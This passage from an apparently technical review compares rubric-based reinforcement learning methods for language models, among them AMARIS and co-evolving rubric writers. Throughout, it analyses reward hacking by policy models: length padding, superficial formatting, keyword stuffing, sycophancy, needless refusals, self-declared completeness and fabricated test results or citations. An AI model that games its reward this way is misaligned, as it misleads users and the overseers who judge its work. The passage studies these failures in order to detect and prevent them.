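| Per-prompt rubrics, memory switched off | 39.6 | 34.1 | 80.9 | 85.6 | 35.7 | 57.7 | 41.2 |
| Per-prompt, recent summaries only | 39.8 | 34.5 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 36.6 | 58.2 | 40.8 |
| Per-prompt, search only | 41.1 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 86.6 | 36.9 | 59.3 | 42.3 |
| Per-prompt, both | 41.6 | 36.0 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 37.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 |

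AMARIS beats the best competing method by 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.0 on HealthBench. Memory can't explain the whole lead, because AMARIS without memory already beats the competing methods on every benchmark. Part of the lead may come from the judge and the reference answers. In another run, the same judge gave each response a single overall score, using the reference answer but no rubric. The resulting policy reached 39.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 33.5 on HealthBench, also above the best competing method on both.

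The comparison with and without memory is therefore more informative. Memory raised all seven scores for both kinds of rubric, by between 0.7 and 3.1 points. In a separate test, revision without memory scored barely higher than an unrevised initial rubric. The paper's error margins, about one point on HealthBench, cover only repeated evaluations of one trained model, not differences between training runs. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain why every score rose.

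For per-prompt rubrics, recent summaries alone added 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, while searching the database added 1.5. The four-step window being empty for most prompts could explain this gap, although Wu and colleagues don't discuss the possibility. Most differences between global and per-prompt rubrics are too small to interpret.

The comparisons omit OnlineRubrics and RLER, although Wu and colleagues cite both as examples of revision based on local evidence. AMARIS without memory is only a rough substitute for either, because OnlineRubrics compares pairs of responses and RLER prunes by standard deviation.

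With a different policy, Qwen3-4B, AMARIS scored 50.1 on GPQA-Diamond with per-prompt rubrics, against 47.2 with a single overall score based on the reference answer. The researchers didn't repeat the memory comparison for this model.

AMARIS also did almost as well when it revised its rubrics less often. With a global rubric, updating every eight steps instead of every step lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 40.9, and scores on six of the seven benchmarks varied by no more than 0.7 points across all the intervals the researchers tried. The benchmark gains therefore seem more likely to have come from gradual improvement of the criteria than from catching exploits before they spread. If catching exploits early were the main source, slower revision should have lowered the scores more.

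### Fewer reversed edits

A rubric writer without a record of past training might add a penalty, remove it a few steps later and then add it again. To measure this, Wu and colleagues counted short-term reversals, in which the rubric writer undid a change within eight steps by deleting or merging the criterion, or by moving its weight at least 0.5 in the opposite direction. Across three runs with global rubrics, keeping a record reduced the count from 118 to 75 (36%). The reduction was similar in science, medicine and instruction following.

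The updater with memory made 3,480 edits in those runs, so it reversed only about 2% of them. The paper doesn't give the total for the updater without memory. If that updater made more edits, it also had more opportunities to reverse them.

Fewer reversals aren't necessarily better. An updater should undo its mistakes quickly, and one that reads its earlier reasoning might stick to a bad decision to stay consistent. The higher benchmark scores make this less worrying, but the reversal count alone measures stability, not whether the edits were right.

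### How the updates change during training

Wu and colleagues also assigned each of the 1,200 updates in these runs to its dominant type:

| Training steps | Defensive | Curriculum | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 52.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| 81–160 | 38.3% | 42.1% | 19.6% |
| 161–240 | 23.8% | 52.9% | 23.3% |
| 241–320 | 15.8% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| 321–400 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 75.0% |

According to the researchers, AMARIS first suppresses bad habits, then raises the standard, and finally keeps the rubric stable. However, the diagnosing model and the updater are both given the current step and the total number of steps. They might favor repairs early in training and stability late because of those numbers, whatever the policy is doing. Giving the models false step numbers would show how much this affects the pattern.

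Most edits adjusted existing criteria. Weight changes made up 32% of edits and wording changes 29%, while new criteria made up 16%. Of the 542 new criteria, 163 were meant to prevent reward hacking. Most deletions came in maintenance updates, when the updater was simplifying the rubric.

Some of those deletions probably removed guards against exploits. In a sample of steps from each phase, the average number of such guards rose from 2.8 at the start to 3.8 in the middle, then fell to 2.1 at the end. Deleting guards has the same drawback as in RLER, but AMARIS can restore them more easily because a model still examines every rollout for signs of hacking and the updater can look up the old guard.

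Meanwhile, the number of bonus criteria rose from about one to between six and seven, out of about 23 in total. These reward optional extras such as giving examples, acknowledging limitations or offering another perspective. A policy can often add these without improving the substance of its answer, so criteria meant to raise the standard could become the next easy way to gain marks.

### What the updater does with its memory

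Wu and colleagues describe four edits in detail. The most persuasive case for memory concerns a user who missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asks whether to double the next one. The policy refused to give any dosing advice and told the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. This refusal probably earned 3.25 of the 4 available points, because the rubric rewarded avoiding harmful advice, avoiding dose changes, recommending a consultation and using cautious language. It lost only the 0.75 points for practical next steps.

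According to the stored records, an earlier general penalty for refusals had led to overly direct answers about risky doses. The updater therefore penalized refusals only when the question was harmless and the response offered neither next steps nor a reason why a professional's assessment was needed. It also lowered the weights on consultation and cautious language, and added 0.9 points for standard guidance with warning signs. Under the new rubric, the same refusal would score at most 1.9 out of 4.3.

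In two other cases, the updater made the rubric more demanding. In the first, a correct answer about a drug that blocks DNA gyrase, a bacterial enzyme, had earned marks for loosely related facts and unnecessary hedging. The updater lowered the weights for both and added a criterion for explaining why the answer follows. It didn't penalize length, because an earlier rule against long answers had made some explanations too brief. In the second, the policy had learned to write exactly three short bullet points about public-key cryptography, but they all made nearly the same vague point about safety. The updater reduced the weight on format from 1 to 0.25 and added criteria for specific, informative content.

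The remaining case shows how a repair can leave a larger problem in place. A user asked for a chemical equation, and the policy gave the correct one under several headings, including "Final Answer" and "Summary". The updater merged three criteria about the final answer into one worth 3.5 points, which requires a single complete answer block. The correct equation itself was worth only 1 point, both before and after. If the judge applies the criteria literally and accepts a complete but wrong equation as an answer to the request, the scores are as follows:

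| Response | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation, stated once | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Correct equation, repeated under several headings | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong equation, stated once in a neat block | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The new rubric discourages repetition, but it also scores a neat wrong answer above a correct one with redundant headings. The updater didn't prevent this even though one of the rollouts it considered had a polished format and wrong chemistry, so retrieving relevant evidence doesn't guarantee that it will act on it. The updater couldn't raise the permanent criterion's weight, but it could have made the 3.5 points depend on a correct equation.

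The records may also contain mistaken conclusions. AMARIS makes nearly three edits per update, often at every step, while the policy keeps changing for other reasons. If refusals become less common after a batch of edits, the updater can't easily determine which edit, if any, caused the change. A wrong explanation can then stay in the database and influence later revisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may return noisy or barely relevant evidence, but accurate retrieval wouldn't correct a false explanation.

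### Do the exploits actually become rarer?

The evidence that AMARIS reduces exploits comes from its own diagnoses. Wu and colleagues took the 334 defensive updates, read the summary that GPT-5.1 had written for each, and classified the main fault it reported. The table shows the counts for the first and last 80 steps of the three runs, with each fault's share of the defensive updates in that period:

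| Main fault | Steps 1–80 | Steps 321–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Padding the length | 31 (25%) | 4 (19%) |
| Superficial formatting | 25 (20%) | 3 (14%) |
| Needless refusal | 20 (16%) | 5 (24%) |
| Claims without evidence | 21 (17%) | 3 (14%) |
| Sycophancy | 17 (13%) | 1 (5%) |
| Keyword stuffing | 12 (10%) | 5 (24%) |

Every count fell, but these are counts of updates, not of responses that contained an exploit. They include only the main fault from each defensive update and nothing from curriculum or maintenance updates, even if some of those updates' rollouts contained exploits. In 116 of the 453 maintenance updates, for example, the updater left the rubric alone mainly to see whether a recent change had worked. Defensive updates fell from 126 to 21 between the two periods, so every fault could appear to decline only because the updater chose other kinds of update.

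Keyword stuffing declined least. Its count fell from 12 to 4 by the middle of training, then rose to 6 and ended at 5. Wu and colleagues suggest that it can return in new forms. The average number of guards was also falling during the rebound, but the counts are too small to tell whether one caused the other.

The diagnoses may also miss the same exploits as the reward, because GPT-OSS-120B produces both. GPT-5.1 then works mainly from those diagnoses. The number of diagnosed exploits would fall whether a repair had succeeded or the models had stopped detecting the exploit.

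Wu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, rate the rubrics without information about which method had produced them. AMARIS's final rubrics scored 8.1 out of 10 for resistance to exploits, compared with 7.3 for rubrics revised without memory and 5.8 for the initial rubrics. This is evidence that the wording improved, but GPT-5.4 did not rate the behavior of policies trained with the rubrics.

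A stronger test would use models from outside the training loop to examine the policy's responses, as Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did. Researchers could use either group's method to compare AMARIS with and without memory.

Researchers could also plant a known exploit. In CHERRL, the test environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward combines scores from a sound judge and a judge deliberately biased towards self-praise. Because the researchers know the bias, they can identify when the policy begins to exploit it and track how far the reward departs from the sound judge's score. Running AMARIS there would show how soon it detected the self-praise, whether a stronger penalty reduced it, and whether it returned after the updater deleted the guard.

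## Training the rubric writer together with the policy

AMARIS gives its rubric writer a memory but never updates the writer's weights. The writers in OnlineRubrics, RLER and CARE are also prompted rather than trained, so they don't learn which of their criteria helped. Several groups have therefore started to train the writer too, usually with GRPO, which here compares several rubrics for the same prompt instead of several answers.

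A rubric writer trained with the policy needs its own reward. If a task has a checkable answer, the writer can be rewarded for criteria that correct answers meet more often than wrong ones. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, RLCER, that trains its writer this way. Open-ended tasks have no such test, so the writer's reward is itself a proxy for rubric quality, and the writer can learn to exploit it just as a policy exploits a rubric.

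### Four designs and their rewards

*EvoRubrics* trains two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on one base model. One adapter answers prompts and the other writes rubrics. At each step the policy writes four answers, the writer produces four rubrics, and the judge scores all 16 combinations. An answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics. The reward for rubric $j$ is

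$$r_j = \tfrac14\left(r_j^{\text{disc}} + r_j^{\text{div}} + r_j^{\text{align}} + r_j^{\text{cons}}\right)$$

The discrimination term $r^{\text{disc}}$ is the standard deviation of the four answers' scores, and the diversity term $r^{\text{div}}$ measures how much the criteria differ in meaning. The human-preference alignment term $r^{\text{align}}$ is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles one that physicians wrote for the same prompt. The constructiveness term $r^{\text{cons}}$ measures how much the answers' scores on the physicians' rubric rise on average after the policy revises them using rubric $j$.

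Despite the similar name, Guan and colleagues' EvoRubric is a separate method, in which one model does both jobs with the same weights. It writes eight answers, reads them alongside the existing criteria, and proposes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the meta-verifier, rejects invalid criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B grades the answers on the rest. The reward for set $m$ is

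$$R_m = \tilde\rho_m + r_m^{\text{meta}} + r_m^{\text{disc}} - \text{penalties}$$

Here $r^{\text{meta}}$ is the share of criteria that pass the meta-verifier, and $r^{\text{disc}}$ is the share of the passing criteria that don't score every answer the same. The consensus term $\tilde\rho$ is the correlation between this criteria set's scores for the eight answers and the average of the other sets' scores, with negative values counted as zero. The method multiplies both $r^{\text{disc}}$ and $\tilde\rho$ by $r^{\text{meta}}$. The penalties apply to long rubrics, sets of more than ten criteria, and sets in which most criteria have the same weight. The policy's own reward combines a fixed base rubric with the new criteria and a pool of up to ten earlier ones.

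*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains two separate models with 8 billion parameters each. The writer reads eight of the policy's answers and gives each criterion a weight $w_m$ from 1 to 5. If a share $\bar v_m$ of the answers meets criterion $m$, the reward for separating them is

$$R^{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A second reward applies the same criteria to seven ranked answers that the writer has not read. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer ranked $i$, then

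$$R^{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This reward is always negative, but it rises as the rubric's scores agree better with the ranking, and pairs near the top count most.

*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) does not change the rubric writer's weights. It tunes a memory of criteria that the writer consults. Each criterion's reward is an expert-verified reference answer's score on it minus the average score of the policy's answers. The memory is sorted by topic, and the writer sees the criteria with the highest rewards from each topic. Once the rewards level off, the researchers train a policy on the resulting rubrics, sample new answers from it and tune the memory again. They call this adversarial refresh, because the new answers already satisfy the old criteria.

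| Design | What changes in training | What the writer reads when it scores the policy | When the writer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | Two adapters on one model | The prompt | Every step |
| EvoRubric | One shared model | The prompt, eight answers and existing criteria | Every step |
| DynamicRubric | Two separate models | The prompt and eight answers | In its own phase, before the policy's |
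| SibylSense | The policy and the writer's memory | The prompt and the memory | Between rounds of policy training |

A rubric writer that is given only the prompt can't detect a new exploit in the policy's current answers. In EvoRubrics, the writer has to generate a relevant criterion by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

### When the easiest difference is a trivial one

All four designs reward criteria that separate answers, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal scores. In an invented example, eight answers respond to a medical question, and a short, sound reference answer is available. The table shows what each design's separation reward would give a single criterion:

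| Criterion | Answers that meet it | EvoRubrics | EvoRubric | DynamicRubric | SibylSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 300 words | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Gives no dangerous dose | 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.11 | +0.13 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes the user's blood-test results, which nobody supplied | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, once half the answers invent results | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

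Every design rewards the rubric writer at least as much for the word limit as for the criterion about the dangerous dose, and three reward it more for the word limit. A writer with no other reward would therefore benefit from looking for differences in length.

This happened in SibylSense. Before the refresh, its memory contained criteria that banned Markdown formatting or limited an answer to three paragraphs, with rewards of up to 1, the maximum. The reference answers probably met these criteria and the policy's answers didn't. No criterion covered whether an answer justified its treatment over the alternatives, although that comparison was essential for one case, a stroke patient. After the refresh, the writer added such a criterion, with a reward of 0.58. The refresh can remove a trivial difference only because the policy first trains on it until the difference disappears.

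The researchers point out that DynamicRubric's separation reward is the same for "at most 300 words" and "more than 300 words", so it needs ranked answers to determine which criterion favors the better answer. For the top two answers, a criterion that only the better one meets earns −0.31, one that doesn't separate them earns −0.69, and one that only the worse one meets earns −1.31. But if the better answer is also the longer one, a criterion that favors length earns −0.31 too. The ranking therefore helps only if the training data includes enough cases where the better answer isn't the longer one.

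In EvoRubric, the meta-verifier's instructions list rewards for length and for irrelevant style among the grounds for rejection. The consensus term gives no protection if the verifier misses such a criterion. Suppose four of the eight answers are long, and one of the long ones recommends a dangerous dose. Three sets of criteria reward length, and the fourth penalizes only the dose. If all of them pass the verifier, the rewards are:

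| Set | Consensus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that reward length | 0.94 | 2.94 |
| The one that penalizes the dangerous dose | −0.38, counted as 0 | 2.00 |

The method also excludes sets with a consensus of 0.2 or less from the policy's reward, so it wouldn't penalize the dangerous answer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't establish correctness.

EvoRubrics relies on the physicians' rubrics for guidance, but they don't catch every error the rubric writer makes. In one training rubric printed in the paper, about urgent signs of throat swelling, the writer deducted 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific medical signs. An answer that did both would lose 13 points in a rubric with only 32 positive points. The writer's prompt calls for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which may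 have encouraged it to penalize things it should have rewarded. Averaging over four rubrics reduces the effect of such a mistake if the other three don't share it.

### Criteria that suit the policy

A writer that shares weights with the policy might tend to write criteria that the policy already meets. The separation rewards prevent the simplest version of this, because a criterion that every answer meets earns nothing. In EvoRubric, the writer also gains nothing when the policy scores well, because GRPO compares rubrics only with other rubrics.

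Criteria that the policy can easily start to meet are harder to exclude. *EvoRubrics* includes a self-supervised variant that uses no physicians' rubrics. It drops the alignment term and measures constructiveness on the writer's own rubric, so a rubric gets a higher reward if the policy can quickly revise its answers to satisfy it. A reminder to drink water would score well because the policy can add it in one sentence. In the full version, the same reminder raises the constructiveness term only if the physicians' rubric also rewards it.

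The results are consistent with this weakness. The researchers describe the variant as effective, and for a 4-billion-parameter policy it raised the score on HealthBench's hard medical cases from 23.8 to 34.0. But the score fell from 45.7 to 41.7 on RaR-Medicine, another medical test, and from 38.8 to 34.5 on FollowBench.

The meta-verifier is copied from the same starting model as the rubric writer, so the two can share errors. Suppose half the answers make the false claim from the limewater example, that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. A criterion that rewards this claim separates the answers, and the meta-verifier may accept it. Freezing the meta-verifier stops it from drifting along with the policy but doesn't correct the errors it started with. GPT-OSS-120B comes from a different model family, but it only applies the criteria and doesn't check whether they are true.

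*EvoLM* (2026) rewards a rubric for widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. On mathematics problems, its trained rubric writer put 80% of the weight on a single criterion that contained the expected answer, such as a maximum area of 144. A small judge can check a number more easily than a proof. But if the writer has the wrong number, the rubric rewards that error. Even when the number is right, a policy can earn most of the marks without a valid derivation.

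Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, also use one model for both jobs. Their system, RACE, stores pairs of answers that an earlier rubric failed to separate. If $m$ is the new rubric's score gap between the two answers and $m_{\text{old}}$ the earlier one, the writer's reward is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

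The system uses the old scores to decide which answer should score higher, even though it stored the pair because those scores were uninformative. If the scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the winner, and a gap of 0.05 in that answer's favour earns the full reward. The rubric writer can then learn to justify an arbitrary choice.

Training the writer doesn't guarantee that its rubrics will keep distinguishing between answers, either. When Chen and colleagues alternated fixed-length phases of policy and writer training, as EvoLM does, every answer got exactly the same reward in 27–32% of the groups they tested up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000. RACE instead starts training the writer when such ties become common, and the researchers report that it beat the best fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks.

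### Demanding the impossible

A rubric writer rewarded for lowering the policy's score could write criteria that no answer can meet. EvoRubrics calls its training adversarial, but its reward has no term for low scores. In all four designs, a criterion that no answer meets gets no reward for separating answers. SibylSense rewards criteria that the policy fails, but only if the reference answer meets them.

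The danger returns when the policy starts to fake compliance. In the last row of the invented table, half the answers make up blood-test results, and in three of the designs the impossible criterion receives as much reward as the word-limit criterion. The policy's update would then reinforce the fabrication. Only SibylSense gives the impossible criterion a negative reward, because the honest reference answer fails it.

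EvoRubric's meta-verifier could reject this criterion, because the verifier's instructions exclude demands that a grader can't verify or a patient can't carry out, such as testing the pH of an ointment at home. But a reasonable demand, such as CARE's requirement to name two studies, can also invite fabrication. The instructions don't exclude that requirement, and nothing in the method checks whether the studies named in an answer exist.

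### How criteria go wrong without a check

Guan and colleagues provide the best evidence of what an unchecked writer learns. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics reviewed the criteria in the pools for 20 prompts, with and without the meta-verifier. After four passes over the training data, they found:

| Fault in the criterion | With the verifier (157 criteria) | Without it (192 criteria) |
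|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 4 | 30 |
| Duplicates another criterion | 2 | 15 |
| Demands an irrelevant style | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length | 0 | 10 |
| Impossible to verify or carry out | 0 | 5 |
| Trivial | 0 | 5 |
| Any of these | 8 (5%) | 75 (39%) |

All three hard cases appear in the unchecked pools, but medically wrong criteria are the largest group. Without the verifier, the share of invalid criteria grew from 12% after the first training pass to 39% after the fourth. With the verifier, it still grew, but only from 1% to 5%.

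The writer may have learned to produce more invalid criteria, but the pool's rules could also have contributed. As in RLER, a criterion leaves the pool once every answer satisfies it, so an invalid criterion that only some answers satisfy can stay longer than a valid one that the policy has learned to satisfy.

The verifier agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of its decisions for the 8-billion-parameter model, but removing it still lowered the policy's score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, to below that of the untrained model. The policy's HealthBench score stayed well above the untrained model's.

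### Whether the policies improve

Guan and colleagues also have the most careful comparison of trained and prompted writers. They ran each method three times, and a judge from outside the training loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the final answers. These are the medical results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Static rubric | 38.9 | 53.0 |
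| Prompted writer, Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| Prompted writer, GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| EvoRubric, complete | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| EvoRubric, writer's reward switched off | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| EvoRubric, no reward for separation | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| EvoRubric, no consensus | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| EvoRubric, no memory | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| EvoRubric, no meta-verifier | 43.1 | 47.8 |

Switching off the writer's reward lowered the HealthBench score by 3.5 points, so training the writer seems to add something beyond the rest of the method. Without the reward for separation, the method did no better than a static rubric. The gain on LLMEval-Med is smaller than the variation between runs. Across five benchmarks, which also cover writing and science, the complete method averaged 56.3, compared with 53.2 for the prompted Qwen3-8B writer and 52.9 for a static rubric. With a 14-billion-parameter model, its lead over both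 shrank to about 2 points.

The annotators also compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred EvoRubric's answer on 42% of prompts and the answer from the policy trained with the prompted Qwen3-8B writer on 28%, with ties on the rest. Against the policy trained with the GPT-4.1 writer, the split was 48% to 38%. With so few prompts, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. EvoRubric's clearest advantage was in conciseness, where it won 54% to 10% and 68% to 14%. This is evidence against padding as the source of its scores. Factual accuracy was about equal, but the annotators more often judged the other methods' answers to be more complete.

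DynamicRubric's gains are larger but harder to attribute to training the writer. The main comparison is with a static rubric that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone:

| Training (Qwen3-8B) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Static rubric, 235B writer | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
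| DynamicRubric, 8B writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded these answers, and DynamicRubric also came first on all four tests when GPT-4.1 was the grader. But the table doesn't include a policy trained with an untrained writer that reads the same eight answers, so the gain could come from reading the answers rather than from training the writer. The paper also doesn't report length-corrected scores, so longer answers may explain part of the gain on AlpacaEval, as they probably did for OnlineRubrics. Another experiment supports continuing to train the writer, because in the second round, a writer updated on the current policy's answers improved the policy more than the previous round's writer did.

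The researchers also tested how often the writer's rubrics ranked the better of two answers higher. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, training raised the accuracy from 36.4% to 57.4%. The starting figure is below 50% because ties count as errors, so breaking ties at random would have raised it. Still, a writer trained only to separate answers, without the ranked ones, scored between 56% and 72% on the four tests that use pairs, so most of its separations favored the better answer. This probably came from the model's existing ability to judge quality, helped by instructions to phrase every criterion as something good and to ignore formatting. Adding the ranked answers raised the average over six benchmarks only from 56.9 to 58.1.

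These tests use other models' answers, but a policy in training can learn to satisfy the criteria without improving. In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and the worse one assumes an implausibly fast rotation. The untrained writer's rubric scored them equally, while the trained writer's rubric gave the better answer 53 and the worse one 24. Yet none of the eight criteria printed from the trained writer's rubric covers whether the rotation speed is plausible. They mostly require the answer to state its values and show particular steps, which a policy could do with wrong numbers.

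Tencent also used DynamicRubric to train the model that answers questions in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test against the previous model, search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose significantly, though these measures reflect engagement more than accuracy. The company does not disclose the size of the increases.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, EvoRubrics scored 42.3 on HealthBench's hard cases, compared with 38.3 for the physicians' static rubrics and 37.7 for the paper's reimplementation of OnlineRubrics. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, it scored 36.6, compared with 27.8 for the static rubrics. Versions without one or more of the writer's rewards, including one with an untrained writer, scored between 29.1 and 34.5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit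 it would appear to have improved. Each experiment was also run only once.

For SibylSense, OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, using the reference answer as a guide:

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original static rubrics | 49.6 | – |
| Prompted writer with examples | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| Tuned memory | 56.0 | 52.6 |
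| Tuned memory and adversarial refresh | 60.6 | 52.9 |

The refresh added 4.6 points in medicine but almost nothing for summaries.

None of the four papers counts exploits in the policy's answers or tracks an outside judge's score alongside the training judge's the way Yang and colleagues did. The outside judges' final grades show that some policies improved, but not whether exploitation had begun.

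Some claims about the rubrics are supported only by another model's preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred EvoRubric's criteria to the prompted Qwen3-8B writer's in 72 of 100 cases with identical answers, and no human made that comparison. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained DynamicRubric writer's criteria to the untrained writer's in 64.3% of comparisons, which is the only systematic evidence that training made the criteria more specific. A model may prefer detailed, professional-sounding criteria even if they are no harder to exploit.

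### Stronger models, human data and computing cost

| Design | Stronger models used in training | Human data | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, DeepSeek-R1 for initial example answers | Physicians' rubrics, except in the self-supervised variant | 78% more time than a static rubric |
| EvoRubric | GPT-OSS-120B as grader | None required | No total reported |
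| DynamicRubric | None required, apart from the source of the rankings | None required if a model ranks the answers | 3 times the GPU hours of training with a simple rule-based reward |
| SibylSense | GPT-4o as judge, Qwen3-32B as writer | Eight expert-verified answers in the main experiments | No comparison reported |

Training the writer removes the need for a stronger model to write criteria, but most of these designs still use one to apply them. DynamicRubric relies least on a stronger model, because copies of one 8-billion-parameter model can serve as policy, writer and judge. However, its ranked answers come from Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 did the ranking.

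On HealthBench, EvoRubric did not benefit from starting with human-written rubrics. It scored 44.6 when it started from experts' rubrics and 45.1 when it started from the model's own. Experts' rubrics did help the static method, raising its score from 38.9 to 41.8.

EvoRubrics takes 1.78 times as much compute per step as the static method but processes half as many prompts, so it takes about 3.6 times as much compute per prompt. DynamicRubric's figure covers only the policy's training, and a static rubric already takes 2.5 times the GPU hours of the rule-based reward, not counting the work of writing the rubric. For EvoRubric, using GPT-4.1 as a prompted writer instead cost only about $186 per run, so a developer might choose a trained writer for its higher scores but would have little reason to choose one to save money.

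## What changes when the reward changes during training

The online methods described so far edit the reward while the policy is still learning from it. This makes the reward nonstationary, so the same response to the same prompt can score differently at different times in training.

Under a static rubric, the same answer receives the same reward at any step, apart from inconsistent marking, so developers can compare rewards from different steps. The policy's answers still change between step 1 and step 300, and an answer's advantage still depends on the others in its group, but neither makes the reward nonstationary. Once the rubric changes, the same answer can receive a different reward, so the reward curve reflects changes in both the policy and the rubric.

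### A flat reward curve can hide a reversed incentive

In the four-rollout example, A earns full marks by announcing that it has covered everything. Suppose the rubric writer adds "does not announce its own completeness" with weight 2, and only A fails it. The five old criteria have weight 1 each, so 7 points are now available:

| Rollout | Old reward | Old advantage | New reward | New advantage |
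|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/5 = 1.00 | +1.51 | 5/7 = 0.71 | −0.58 |
| B | 4/5 = 0.80 | +0.30 | 6/7 = 0.86 | +1.73 |
| C | 3/5 = 0.60 | −0.90 | 5/7 = 0.71 | −0.58 |
| D | 3/5 = 0.60 | −0.90 | 5/7 = 0.71 | −0.58 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The update now discourages the announcement and reinforces the best honest answer almost six times as strongly as before. But the mean reward is 0.75 both before and after the change, so a chart of average training reward would be flat at the step where the incentive reversed.

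If the old criteria have total weight $W$ and the old mean reward is $m$, then adding a criterion of weight $w$ that a share $p$ of the rollouts meets gives a new mean of

$$m' = \frac{Wm + wp}{W + w}$$

The new criterion moves the mean towards $p$, the fraction of rollouts that meet it. Here three of the four rollouts meet it and the old mean was also three quarters, so the mean stays the same at any weight.

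The reward curve can also change while the incentives stay the same. If the writer had instead added a criterion of weight 1 that none of the four rollouts meets, the mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If all four met it, the mean would rise to 0.79. The advantages would not change in either case.

Rewards under different rubrics are not comparable, either between training steps or between runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their chart of training rewards, which plots each method's score under the rubrics it was using at the time.

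### Why GRPO can work with a revised rubric

GRPO calculates advantages separately for each group of rollouts. If the judge scores the whole group with one version of the rubric, the group's advantages depend only on that version. Revising the rubric between steps therefore requires no special treatment.

Revising the rubric while a group is being marked does cause trouble. Suppose the judge marks A before the new criterion is added and the other three after. The rewards are 1.00, 0.86, 0.71 and 0.71, which give advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. These are the same as the old advantages, so the revision has no effect. Using one version of the rubric for each group, chosen before marking starts, prevents this.

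Similar mixing can happen across prompts. Wu and colleagues normalize rewards over the whole batch as well as within each group, which compares scores on the same scale only if all prompts share one rubric. If each prompt has its own rubric and one rubric becomes stricter, answers to that prompt can look worse than answers to other prompts, even though only the rubric has changed.

Shao and colleagues let rollout generation run one step apart from policy updates, so RLER's rubric writer reads answers from a slightly older policy. That lag is small, but a training program that stored rollouts with their rewards and reused them much later would bring back the old rubric's incentives. Storing the judge's mark on each criterion would help, because the program could then recalculate rewards from those marks if the weights changed. New or reworded criteria would still need new marks.

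Revising the reward causes a further problem in some algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second network, called a value function, to predict the reward and uses its predictions in place of the group mean. After a revision, the network keeps predicting the old reward until it learns the new one. If a stricter rubric lowers the typical reward from 0.75 to 0.55, an answer that scores 0.65 is now better than average, but the network still predicts 0.75, so the answer's advantage is −0.10 instead of +0.10.

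If these errors are the same for every answer to a prompt, they cancel over many samples but make each update noisier. PPO usually also relies on predictions made partway through a response, and mistakes in those predictions can bias the update. If the network still predicts a high reward after a statement that the answer is complete, training can keep reinforcing the words that lead up to that statement. OnlineRubrics, RLER, CARE and AMARIS avoid this problem because they train with GRPO.

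### Old rewards keep their influence

Correct advantages at the current step don't remove what the policy learned from the earlier rubric. Li and colleagues derive this for an idealized update that raises the expected reward while keeping the new policy close to the previous one:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left\{\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_t(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right\}$$

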